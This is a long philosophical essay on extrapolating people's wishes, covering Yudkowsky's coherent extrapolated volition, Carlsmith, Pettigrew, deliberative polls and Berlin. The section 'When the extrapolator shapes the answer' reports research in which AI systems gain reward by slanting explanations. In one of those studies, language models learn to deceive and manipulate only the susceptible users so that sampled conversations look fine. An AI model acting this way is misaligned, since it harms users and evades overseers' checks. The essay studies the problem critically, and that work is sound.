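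The claim that there are no examples of extrapolation is too strong, because we have short ones with known answers, such as when someone learns that the fish has gone bad and orders something else. We have no examples of long extrapolations, but we also have none of anyone who loves eight billion people and has the power to reshape their world.

Love may not be much simpler, either, because it gives Abe a reason to help Bea but he still needs some other way to find out what would help her. To decide whether the house would be good for her, he might ask whether she would still want it after a winter of damp walls and a two-hour drive to work. He would then be extrapolating, because he is asking what she would want if she knew more. Otherwise he needs a theory of what is good for people, and Prinzing relies on having one. Prinzing admits that a religious zealot might sincerely try to benefit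 someone by converting them by force. He answers that the zealot has false beliefs about well-being, and that a superintelligence would have better ones. He also says that people largely agree about which things are good for a person, even if they disagree about why. That is plausible for food and friendship, but it won't help Abe much with the house.

### Why the improvements might carry the authority

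Empathy and care seem least adequate when a person's whole society is wrong. Yudkowsky wants an extrapolation to reach the moment when people realise with horror that some normal practice is a crime, as happened with slavery. He suggests that we might one day feel this way about keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school.

If you had empathised perfectly with a contented slaveholder in 1800, you would have understood why slavery seemed normal to him, but you would not have found a condemnation of it, because he hadn't made one. An extrapolation could find one only by changing him. Yudkowsky similarly thinks there may be "light within me that I do not realize", which he would acknowledge if somebody showed it to him. He therefore treats the answer he would give after the improvements as the right one, and his present answer as an attempt at it.

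One could object that the slaveholder lacked empathy for the people he enslaved. This is probably true of many slaveholders, and it suggests that more empathy belongs among the improvements. But the slaveholder himself needs that empathy, and a helper who merely empathises with him doesn't supply it.

A more serious difficulty is that if the improvements carried all the authority, it wouldn't matter whose mind they improved. Yudkowsky considers something close to this when he suggests that, if extrapolating the wishes of actual people turned out badly, programmers might start instead from "an idealized generic human". Such a person's wishes might be admirable, but Fred could fairly complain that they weren't his. Yudkowsky mentions the generic human only as a fallback, and elsewhere insists that a procedure can find out what is better only by looking at the person. He compares a volition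 to a mountain that the extrapolation has to climb from the foothills of the current self. On this account, the improved Fred has authority over the actual Fred only because the actual Fred's own standards led to him.

### Reading the changes off the person

A natural compromise is that empathy supplies M, the model of the person, and idealisation supplies C, the changes. This fits the box case exactly, since the helper learns from Fred that he wants the diamond and from the world that it is in box B. It also explains why someone can be good at one task and not the other. A swindler may understand Fred perfectly but have no idea how to improve him, while a wise stranger may know a lot about clear thinking and nothing about Fred. The two tasks also need different evidence, because we can test a model by its predictions but have to argue about what counts as an improvement.

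The compromise has a problem when the improvement must also come from the person. Suppose Fred acts on whichever is stronger, his hatred of Steve (6) or his scruples about killing (5). As things stand, he will kill Steve. The rule for changing him is to halve whatever he most wishes he had less of.

| What the helper believes about Fred | Hatred after the change | Scruples after the change | Result |
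|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred 6, and he wishes he hated less | 3 | 5 | He spares Steve |
| Hatred 8, and he wishes he hated less | 4 | 5 | He spares Steve |
| Hatred 6, and he wishes he were less squeamish | 6 | 2.5 | He kills Steve |

If the first row is correct, the helper in the second row has badly misjudged how much Fred hates Steve but still gets the right answer. The helper in the third row knows exactly how strong both feelings are but gets the opposite answer, because of a mistake about what Fred wants to be like. That mistake is in M, and it leads to the wrong answer by putting the wrong change into C.

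With several changes, the two tasks alternate. Let M₀ be the actual person and r a rule for reading an improvement off a person. Then:

c₁ = r(M₀), M₁ = c₁(M₀)

c₂ = r(M₁), M₂ = c₂(M₁)

and so on. A Fred who hates less may have new ideas about what else is wrong with him, so the helper has to understand him afresh before making the next change. Yudkowsky's way of defining wisdom in rounds has this form. In an extrapolation like this, a helper can't finish the empathy and then begin idealising.

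The rule r still has to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky wants volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which suggests asking Fred for the rule as well. But the helper already needs a rule to decide which version of Fred to ask and how to interpret his reply. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Programmers would have to write the first version of the rule, and people's extrapolated wishes could later replace it.

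So the compromise works for missing facts, but it works less well the more the changes depend on the person's ideals. For someone like Fred, with his hatred, it hardly divides the labour. This also limits how much a model's accuracy should reassure us. The studies of relatives and simulated people mostly tested predictions of tastes, opinions and choices, whereas a long extrapolation depends on knowing which of their own desires people would rather not have.

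### Extrapolating compassion without hatred

People who want extrapolation to be about empathy may instead mean that empathy is the part of us worth extrapolating. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who bias the procedure towards positive emotions, so that it extrapolates people's compassion and ignores their hatred.

He argues that the programmers used their own human minds to decide that compassion was positive and hatred wasn't, so an extrapolation of human wishes already includes that judgement, as part of the wish to be better people. He would rather build the ability to make such judgements into the procedure than have programmers guess which emotions are good. Guessing also has a practical risk, because a programmer who removed everything that looked like hatred might also remove the anger that makes people stand up to a bully, and on reflection most of us would want to keep that.

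Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who think the rest of humanity is too nasty to extrapolate. To call others nasty, you must be comparing them with a nicer standard in your own mind. When people imagine a horrible result and say "Yuck", the procedure should follow the part of them that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the result.

This shows that the people who complain have such a standard, but not that everyone does. Yudkowsky himself worries that only 20% of people might be kind, or become kind through extrapolation, and that they account for all the famous acts of kindness. He doubts that most people lack the wish to be better, because the wish looks culturally universal, but he calls his own evidence for this worthless.

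Selfishness would stop the 80% who don't care about fairness from choosing a hell for themselves. But they might agree to let anyone with enough computing power use it however they like, even to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. They would lose nothing by this, and only the other 20% would object. The 80% might even vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions.

Yudkowsky has one reason to think kindness will carry more weight than you would expect from the number of kind people. When two groups hate each other, their wishes cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This only helps those whose wishes are counted, though. Victims who will be created later have no wishes yet to set against their torturer's.

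Even so, he won't add a rule that guarantees kindness, because every such rule complicates the procedure and gives the programmers another chance to be wrong. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. The unaltered procedure might also have led to a kinder humanity, which the programmers would have spoiled because they didn't trust other people. He would let them refuse to run a procedure they wanted no part in, and then try another starting point, such as a generic human with an initial push towards altruism. But he would allow only about three attempts, because people who keep trying starting points until they like the result are choosing the result themselves.

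Yudkowsky would accept a push towards altruism as a last resort. Such a push is a bias towards compassion, which is roughly what Prinzing proposes from the start. Prinzing's machine would love people whether or not most of them wished to be kinder. It would presumably also protect the beings in the torture example if they count as persons, though Prinzing might let the machine decide whether they do. If the 80% really are unkind, this is a strong argument for his proposal. But the designers would have to decide for everyone that kindness is better, and a zealot equally sure of his own values could use the same argument to build those in.

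## Judging whether an extrapolation is correct

The procedure that decodes Fred's wishes from the waving leaves of a potted plant would give an answer to every question about him. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object to it, and jokes that he isn't basing this on imagining the leaves waving westward. But if you used the procedure to check whether it was a good guide to Fred, somebody could decode the leaves' movement as a yes. So a procedure can produce a favourable verdict on itself and still have nothing to do with Fred.

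One might check an extrapolation against at least five other things: what the changed Fred would actually say, what the present Fred would accept, what a later Fred would be glad of, what other procedures produce, and what is good regardless of what Fred wants.

### What the changed person would really say

On the simplest standard, an extrapolation is correct if the person, changed in the way described, would give the extrapolated answer. The potted plant fails this standard because its leaves are not evidence of what Fred would say if he knew more.

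But *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows that a prediction can be true and still be a bad guide. Enough brainwashing, rewiring or blows to the head could make nearly anyone want to eat bricks. A helper may correctly predict that Fred would want bricks after such treatment, but nobody should bring a brick to Fred as he is now. A defender can answer that accuracy was only meant to test the prediction, and that choosing the changes is a separate task. That is fair, but it leaves us without a test for choosing the changes, which is the harder task.

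Sometimes there may also be no truth for the prediction to match, as with the questions "If you were a river, would you flow fast or slow?" and "If you were an egg, would you be rotten?" Carlsmith suspects that "What would an ant value if it had full information?" is another such question. He also wonders whether someone deciding whether to put down their dog Fido should consult "the nearest galaxy-brained former-Fido".

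The hunter-gatherer Fred is an easier case than the egg, because we can describe a process of education that starts with him. But the correct answer is still a range, and a single conversation with one future Fred can't confirm it. You would need to make many such forecasts and check whether the things given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

### What the person would accept once it was explained

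An extrapolation might instead be correct if the person as they are now would agree with it after hearing the reasons. This test rules out the bricks as well as the plant. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should normally extrapolate no further than this, and should accept Fred's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. These are reasons to be cautious about acting on an extrapolation, but they don't show that Fred's disagreement makes it false.

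Suppose you could show a white farmer in the America of 1800 what the country would be like in 2000. He would probably be delighted to learn that smallpox is gone and that most children live to grow up. But when he saw that slavery is illegal, that women vote, and that black and white people marry one another, he might refuse to believe that he could ever want such a country, and a fuller explanation might just make him angrier. If his agreement is the test, then any extrapolation in which he comes to condemn slavery is wrong, even though an enslaved man on the next farm would have agreed at once that slavery is wrong.

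Ignorance probably doesn't explain all of the farmer's objections. He might also be appalled that his descendants keep thousands of nuclear weapons, and plenty of people in 2000 would agree with him. So his refusals are evidence, but they don't settle which of the two Americas is mistaken.

The farmer might be persuaded by the explanation after ten years of reading and living among abolitionists, but by then he would have changed so much that we would no longer be asking the farmer of 1800.

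In a discussion of *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, somebody considers a person who wants the blue box but would on reflection want the red one. They propose letting the person take the blue box, and handing over the red one only after convincing them that they really want it. The proposal makes an exception for a blue box that contains a horrible violent death.

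Persuading the person respects them more than switching the boxes would, but it is only as good as the method of persuasion. Carlsmith discusses a test, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that counts against a method if it would have worked whatever its message was. For example, an orator who could talk you into anything is a poor guide to what you want. But people's attachment to their home towns also fails this test, since they would have loved a different town had they grown up there, and few would call that brainwashing. A message could also pass the test, because it works only through what it says, and still seem more like an attack on the mind than an insight.

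### What the person would be glad of afterwards

Perhaps the later self should decide, since that self will live with the result. Yudkowsky appealed to the later self in two of his original complaints about box A, that Fred would be disappointed and that he would look back and wish he had chosen B. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) examines this kind of reasoning, which he calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, in cases where a choice changes what the chooser values.

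Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would very probably cause a child conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived in three months would face no such risk. Whether or not she waits, she will love the particular child she has and be glad of her choice. Both choices therefore pass the test, although she clearly ought to wait.

Cheragh has the opposite problem, in that neither of her choices passes the test. She has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had written it.

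Pettigrew also has a case in which the test picks the wrong option. A cafeteria offers two menus, each consisting of a pill that alters your tastes followed by a dessert. These ratings out of 10 are invented, but follow his description:

| Menu | Your rating of lemon sorbet after the pill | Your rating of dark chocolate ice cream after the pill | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A, then sorbet | 8 | 9 | Sorbet (8) |
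| Pill B, then ice cream | 1 | 2 | Ice cream (2) |

After the first menu you will wish you had been given the ice cream, and after the second you will be glad you weren't given the sorbet. Pettigrew thinks you should obviously take the first menu. When you are glad, you are comparing what you got with what you didn't get, using tastes that the choice gave you, and that is the wrong comparison here.

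His own proposal is to take a weighted average of the ratings of a person's past, present and future selves, each applied to the life the person would actually have. Aneri is choosing between police work and a conservation job. She now rates police work 2 and conservation 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate the job 18. If she takes the conservation job, she will still rate it 6. If her future self as a police officer gets a weight of w, and her past and present selves share the rest, police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w. This is higher than conservation's score of 6 if w is more than a quarter.

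Pettigrew would give less weight to selves whose values are far from the present ones. Suppose Fernando can now commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want to leave that money to his children instead. The more strongly the older Fernando would object, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less weight his objection gets. This protects people from being overruled by a future self who has become a fanatic, but it would also discount the objections of the farmer of 1800's future self if he had become an abolitionist.

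Pettigrew asks how people should choose for themselves, and he doesn't offer the weights as a test of extrapolations. Someone who wanted to use later gladness as such a test could require the change in values to be a good one. Aneri's later contentment might count for more if she had discovered that she likes working within rules, and for less if the job had simply worn her down. But the test would then depend mostly on a judgement about which changes are good.

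### What other reasonable procedures return

If several sensible ways of extrapolating Fred agree, that seems a good sign. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five procedures has an 80% chance of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five agree on the wrong answer is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five start from the same model of Fred, and there is a 20% chance that this model is wrong about what matters, they will all be wrong together one time in five. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the procedures get their information about Fred in different ways.

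This treats agreement between procedures as evidence of correctness. One could instead define correctness as agreement, so that Fred's considered wish is whatever all the reasonable procedures return, and they could never all be wrong. Carlsmith imagines a case that makes this definition hard to accept. On the way to full information, a person might meet an idea that takes over every version of them, however careful. All the procedures would then agree, but something would still seem to have gone wrong.

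Somebody also has to decide which procedures are reasonable. The potted plant's result differs from all the others, and we exclude it because we already think the plant has nothing to do with Fred. It would be harder to decide whether to exclude a procedure that never lets Fred take religious arguments seriously.

### What is good whatever the person wants

Some people think that certain things are good whether or not anyone wants them. One could then call an extrapolation correct if it leads the person to want those things. This would answer Enoch's challenge to the subjectivists, which was to explain why improving people's desires makes sense. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a hopeful version, in which most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, accurately understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. If so, even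 a global dictator might have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future.

Measuring an extrapolation against an independent good doesn't test whether it matches Fred's wishes. If the extrapolated Fred wants something bad, either the helper made a mistake or Fred would really want something bad, and somebody using this test can't tell which. A helper who already knew what was good could also pursue it directly, without extrapolating Fred's wishes.

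In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith describes how he used to justify extrapolating without settling whether such a good exists. If value is independent of us and our idealised selves would always find it, idealising leads to the truth. If it is independent but they would sometimes miss it, idealising is still our best attempt. If it depends entirely on what they want, idealising is right by definition. Carlsmith still has some sympathy for this argument, but he now thinks these theories affect too many other moral questions for anyone to stay neutral between them. He also doubts that "idealise yourself" is a definite enough instruction to follow.

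### A novel that makes people selfish

One of Carlsmith's examples shows how widely the results of the five standards can differ. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn to your dismay that a certain novel would convince you to become an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. If an extrapolation of your preferences includes reading it, the result is "I should put myself first".

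| Standard | Does the answer pass? |
|---|---|
| What the changed person would really say | Yes |
| What you would accept once it was explained | No, unless the explanation is the novel |
| What you would be glad of afterwards | Yes |
| What other reasonable procedures return | Only if reasonable procedures include the novel |
| What is good whatever you want | Only if egoism is true |

Carlsmith asks whether the book is brainwashing or a window onto a more compelling way of life. After reading it you would say the latter, but we would expect you to say that in either case. He gives a similar example of a machine that produces bliss. It rewards the brain in the same way as travel, good food or love, but so strongly that people who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good. They may have become addicted or found out how good the experience is.

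### Asking what a wiser self would want

You need to know what counts as wiser before you can ask a wiser version of yourself whether to read the novel. If the novel is insightful, the wiser version has read it, and if it is brainwashing, the wiser version hasn't. Carlsmith compares appealing to a wiser self with saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect.

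As Carlsmith argues, requiring people to approve of the procedure after it has changed their values doesn't help, because such "self-ratification" is too easy to achieve. The egoist will approve of having read the novel, because it led him to what he now regards as the right values. Anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also get you to say that the brainwashing had shown you the truth.

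Yudkowsky's solution is to define wisdom in rounds, starting with the standards the person has now. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* argues for this by imagining ancient Greeks who must give a very capable machine its goal. If they gave it their current values, they would force later generations to live by them. They also can't tell it to work out what is "right", because the machine needs a question it can compute. But they may have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and that they themselves might be wrong about some things. So they can have the machine start with their current views and work out how those views would change.

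Starting from the person's actual standards avoids the circle, but Carlsmith finds three difficulties. People may be as torn about how to improve themselves as they are about everything else. We also need a reason to let their wishes about their own desires overrule those desires, since both are just things they want. And people can be wrong about how to improve. Someone might happily agree to stare at whirling pixels that will scramble their values, or choose a method of reflection that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned much. We would like to say that they wouldn't choose this if they were wiser, but that brings back the circle.

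A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". You can often build a version of yourself that you would trust more than your present self, for instance by removing an urgent danger, and let that version choose the next step. The commenter thought this useful for only a few steps before the hard questions return, and thought even the simplest step involves value judgements.

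A series of small changes, each of which you approve, can also add up to one you would have rejected at once at the start. Suppose your concern for others stands at 100, and every version of you will approve a change of up to 1 point from its current level. A hundred approved steps could then take your concern to zero.

How far the changes can go depends on who approves them. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a 2026 essay, a commenter describes two schemes for people who alter their own minds. In the first, you try out a major change in isolation and are then restored to your earlier state, after which you read the record of the trial and decide whether to adopt the change for good. In the second, a copy of roughly your original self has to approve every major shift in belief. The first scheme would catch a change with a horrible side effect that nobody had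 thought of, but it would miss a slow drift, because the self judging each change drifts too. The second would catch the drift, but it would also hold you to the limits of the person you started as, which is a problem if that person is the farmer of 1800. The commenter wasn't sure which scheme is better.

### Galaxy Joe and the ghosts

Carlsmith examines what he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable relative to you if, and because, you would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. This was roughly his best guess about ethics, but he came to think it has three problems, which he labels circularity (the problem just described), indeterminacy and passivity.

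He illustrates indeterminacy with Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in enormously complex patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal to Joe, but says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

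Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Joe can't see, or he may have gone wrong. Joe can't settle this by checking whether Galaxy Joe still has his values, because on this theory Joe's values are whatever Galaxy Joe's attitudes make them. Other ways of giving Joe full information might also produce Joes who want different things, partly because of path dependence.

More checking doesn't obviously help. You could define what is valuable as what you would want if ten copies of you thought for a thousand years, and took each step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. But it's unclear why you should choose those numbers rather than a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith pictures an endless army of ghostly copies of himself, none of whom can move until all their supervisors have arrived.

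Passivity is the problem that each version of you, actual or idealised, waits for another to decide. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do in your current situation. But what you would do is try to do what you should, which is circular. At some point you have to choose without relying on the theory for the answer.

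Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisors whose authority depends on the person they advise. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, along with whatever in him produced it. The friend can respond to the fact that he would become like Voldemort in certain conditions as he would to any other fact.

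Carlsmith still uses such advisors. He imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself and build a civilisation. He would defer to the civilisation early on, but become less sure as it grew stranger. Eventually there would be nothing left to discover about whether he should follow it, and he would have to decide.

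This is better advice for Joe than for somebody extrapolating Joe. If part of what he wants depends on a choice he hasn't made, a helper can at most predict the choice, and a prediction lacks the authority that Carlsmith gives to the act of choosing. Yudkowsky makes a similar allowance for humanity as a whole. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made, he wants the machine to leave the options open and wait.

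### Letting the actual person choose

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, accepts that a person has many ideal selves and proposes that the actual person should choose between them. In his example, Greenie wants good health, interesting work, close relationships and above all to protect the environment. Fully informed and consistent versions of her might be a conservationist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker or a violent eco-terrorist. Each would give her different advice, and the eco-terrorist and the conservationist would be appalled by each other.

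Horne objects to letting the ideal selves vote, though he thinks some voting system could probably deal with the ties. If what Greenie should do depends on an enormous election among people she might have been, she will hardly ever know the result. She might also be unmoved by it, since the winning voters may have had reasons that contradict one another.

So Horne suggests that Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves wants her to do, namely the one she would choose to be if she could survey them all. She appoints that self as a kind of trustee, who decides what is best for her and need not follow her present preferences. Horne thinks people already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the person it would make them.

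It seems odd to idealise Greenie because she is ignorant and inconsistent, and then let her choose among the idealised candidates while she is still both. Horne replies that every candidate is already informed and consistent, so she can't choose one who has made that kind of mistake. This is a good reply, but the eco-terrorist can be informed and consistent too. Horne himself imagines Greenie looking at the eco-terrorist and realising that this is what she has been looking for all along.

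The proposal also works only if there is a definite answer to which self Greenie would choose. Horne acknowledges that the problem remains if there isn't one. Carlsmith worries that such choices might vary with the weather or with what someone had for breakfast. The actual Greenie can't survey all her ideal selves, so a helper would have to extrapolate this choice too.

Another reply is to accept the vagueness, since a theory needn't be more precise than its subject. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that hardly any of his idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagree about what Galaxy Joe likes. If so, it would be a mistake for him to do these things, whether or not one self has the final say. A vague theory is often enough for a helper who mainly wants to avoid disasters, but it won't help Joe choose between the mirrors and the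 puppies.

### What voters wanted after a long weekend

For shorter extrapolations, one can give people information and time to talk, and see what they want afterwards. Political scientists do this in *deliberative polls*. In one of the largest, America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States met for a long weekend in 2019. They read briefing materials with arguments for and against various policies, discussed them in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts with opposing views. They answered the same survey before and after, as did a control group of more than 800 voters who did not attend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe the event in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021).

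Many opinions changed a lot, and the parties moved closer together. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%, and Democrats became less keen on some of their own side's most ambitious spending proposals. Opinions might have shifted that month anyway, so the effect of the weekend is the change among those who attended minus the change in the control group, who didn't attend.

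Researchers could use a poll like this to score a model's predictions, but only predictions of how people's views change over a few days, with particular briefings and fellow participants. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also change their views more easily than people who would refuse.

The poll can't show that the later answers are better. Participants had more information when they gave them, which is a point in their favour. But they had also spent days being polite to people they disagreed with, and some may have moved towards the middle to get along. Researchers could separate these influences to some extent by giving some people only the briefing and others only the time together. Even then, a Republican who thinks the organisers chose the wrong facts would have no reason to accept the new answers as what Republicans really want.

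### When the extrapolator shapes the answer

Unlike the organisers of a deliberative poll, who aren't scored on which opinion the voters reach, a machine that both predicts what people will want and talks to them might improve its score by influencing them. Suppose it predicts that Fred will want to be a lifeguard once he understands the job. There is a 60% chance that he will if the machine explains the job fairly, and a 95% chance if it talks mostly about sunshine. When its designers score it by whether its prediction came true, it will do better on average by giving the slanted explanation, and anyone who sees only the score will think it is an excellent judge of Fred.

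Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). AI training methods usually assume that people's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues show that when preferences change and the system can influence them, these methods may reward the system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. They built a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can shift with each action the system takes, and used it to compare eight definitions of what it would mean to serve that person.

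Some of the obvious definitions resemble the standards already discussed. If the system serves the preferences people have at the start, it has no incentive to change them, but it will hold people to wishes they may have good reason to outgrow. If it serves the preferences they end up with, it has an incentive to make them easy to please. It could instead serve the preferences they would have developed without it, but these may not be good, and somebody has to work out what they would have been. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight definitions either allow influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be much use.

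Later experiments suggest that such influence could also be hard to spot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to get them by manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A random sample of conversations would therefore have shown mostly good behaviour. The users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how often real people would be manipulated this way.

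As a precaution, the system could write down its prediction and seal it, and people who haven't seen it could then explain the lifeguard's job to Fred. This removes the incentive to slant the explanation, but it works only when the change is small enough to carry out on the real Fred. If the system instead simulates Fred's next fifty years, it has to choose what the simulated Fred reads and whom he meets, and no outsider can explain things to him fairly.

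### The dispute over Vladimir Putin

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka imagines that Putin has everything he wants, is under no pressure to hold on to power, and can make himself as wise and well informed as he likes. Habryka expects that Putin would then want a world of flourishing people, as he thinks the vast majority of humans would. He claims that Putin's extrapolated wishes would be much better than those of a random non-human mammal, or of a present-day AI system left to itself. He does not claim that all minds end up with the same values, and he allows that even humans might differ radically from one another after enough reflection.

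Part of Habryka's argument is about what Putin is like now. He thinks that people rise to the top of an autocracy mainly through competence, and that much of the cruelty comes from what they have to do to stay there, such as paying off cronies and crushing rivals. He points out that Putin has friends, and presumably people he loves. Thane Ruthenis, one of several critics in the comments, replies that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that some enjoy having a group they are allowed to be cruel to. They disagree about the model, M, and evidence about Putin could in principle help settle it.

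They also disagree about what reflection would do to cruelty. Ruthenis imagines a zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If he wants this only because he thinks God does, he might stop wanting it on learning that there is no God. But if the wish has become part of his picture of a just world, it could outlive the belief. Another commenter describes a man who hates someone called Bob so much that no amount of suffering for Bob is enough. Habryka thinks such a man would recognise a dysfunctional loop and not endorse it. The commenter answers that the man might also see that reflection could make him forgive Bob, and arrange his reflection to prevent this.

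The dispute here is about C, especially who controls it. If Putin decides how he will reflect, as in Christiano's proposal, he can protect any desire he likes. If someone else decides, they can make sure he examines his hatreds, but he could complain that the result is partly theirs.

Even people who agreed on how likely a good result is might disagree about whether to risk it. Habryka puts his confidence in Putin's case at over 90%. If it is exactly 90%, and a good future counts as +1 and an empty one as 0, the gamble is worse than an empty future whenever the bad future is worse than −9. Habryka thinks a bad result would probably be limited, since a dictator who hates Bob can torture Bob without creating trillions of copies of him. Another commenter would prefer no future to a new paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Ruthenis thinks that Putin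 in control of an extremely capable AI would currently be a worse prospect than extinction.

Both sides are judging by their own values when they call the result good or bad. An extrapolation could start from what Putin cares about, make only changes he would approve, and still horrify everyone else. It would then be a correct account of what he wants*, but there would be good reason not to give it to him.

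Zach Stein-Perlman raised the more practical doubt that Putin might not reflect much at all. People dislike changing their minds, and may not listen to an AI that tells them they have been wrong. Habryka answered that Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to acquire more of it. But another commenter pointed out that someone can become far cleverer without ever questioning their values. In that case, what Putin would want after reflection would make no difference, because he would use the AI to get what he wants now.

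## Choosing between the stated wish and the extrapolated one

Even after a helper has extrapolated someone's wishes as carefully as possible, the person may ask for something else. Fred has heard the evidence that the diamond is in box B, but he still wants box A. Yudkowsky's rule that human helpers should stop where a friend would readily agree leaves the choice to Fred, because people extrapolate one another badly and like to interfere.

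The urge to interfere pushes errors in extrapolation in one direction, so someone who would like to run Fred's life will tend to conclude that Fred's volition supports it. This makes matters worse than bad extrapolation alone, which would only be a reason for modesty. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. He notes that society allows exceptions, such as parents deciding for their children, and calls these exceptions dangerous.

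Both reasons concern the faults of human helpers, and Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to genies. Suppose Fred makes a wish that will kill him. The genie explains the danger, Fred tells it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. Fred loses only a diamond if a friend gives way to him over the boxes, but there is no limit to the harm a genie could do by giving way.

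Even so, a powerful machine shouldn't necessarily act on its own guesses. If the results of an extrapolation vary or conflict too much, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to fail visibly and safely by leaving the problem pending and calling a programmer, suspending itself, or shutting down in a controlled way.

### Warnings and instructions

A calculation shows when Yudkowsky is right to trust a distant extrapolation more as a warning than as an instruction. Suppose the philosopher who longs to be a lifeguard is about to resign, and an extrapolation implies that he would regret it and should wait a month. If he heeds this warning, he avoids a loss of 100 if it is right and loses 5 by waiting if it is wrong. Now suppose he is happily employed, and an extrapolation implies that he should resign for reasons he can't follow. If he follows this instruction, he gains 5 if it is right and loses 100 if it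 is wrong. Let q be the chance that the extrapolation is right.

- He should heed the warning if 100q is more than 5(1 − q), so if q is above about 5%.
- He should follow the instruction if 5q is more than 100(1 − q), so if q is above about 95%.

The ten-step extrapolation described earlier has a 60% chance of being right, which is high enough for the warning but far too low for the instruction.

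If he would also lose 100 by waiting a month, because the beach is hiring only this week, both thresholds move to 50% and the asymmetry disappears.

When a choice is postponed, it also matters who holds power in the meantime. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Wei Dai argues that humanity shouldn't yet hand parts of the universe to AIs with different values, because it can always do so later if it favours this on reflection. Carlsmith replies that the programmers of an extrapolating machine could use the same argument to empower only themselves, and share power with the rest of humanity later if their own extrapolated wishes favoured it. Wei Dai answers that many people who seemed idealistic have refused to give up power once they had it, so it is more prudent never to take that much. A helper who holds back Fred's choice until Fred is wiser is in a similar position,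 since the helper also decides when Fred is wise enough.

### Berlin's warning

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how people can use the idea of a "real" self to justify coercion. He distinguished negative liberty, the extent to which nobody stops you from doing what you might want to do, from positive liberty, which is being your own master. He thought the positive sense respectable, but being your own master suggests that you have two selves, a "real" one that reasons and a lower one that needs discipline. Other people can then claim to speak for the real one, and may identify it with something larger than you, such as a church, a class or a state. They can then force you to obey and say that this makes you freer, since your real self wanted it all along.

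Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone actually chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not. An extrapolated preference is that kind of hypothetical choice, so the charge applies to any helper who treats it as Fred's own decision.

Berlin allowed that people might sometimes force a man to do something for his own good when he is too blind to see that good, and that he might benefit. But Berlin rejected the further claim that, because the man has really willed it, he isn't being coerced.

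Defenders of extrapolation can therefore agree with much of this. An extrapolation is a prediction, and predicting that Fred would come to want box B is not claiming that he has chosen it. They can also point out that the extrapolation is supposed to start from Fred's own standards, not those of a church or a state.

They can add that overruling a person's action sometimes serves what that person wants now. John Stuart Mill gives the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks you may seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a danger that he will fall, and he might have a reason to risk it, Mill thinks you should warn him and then let him decide.

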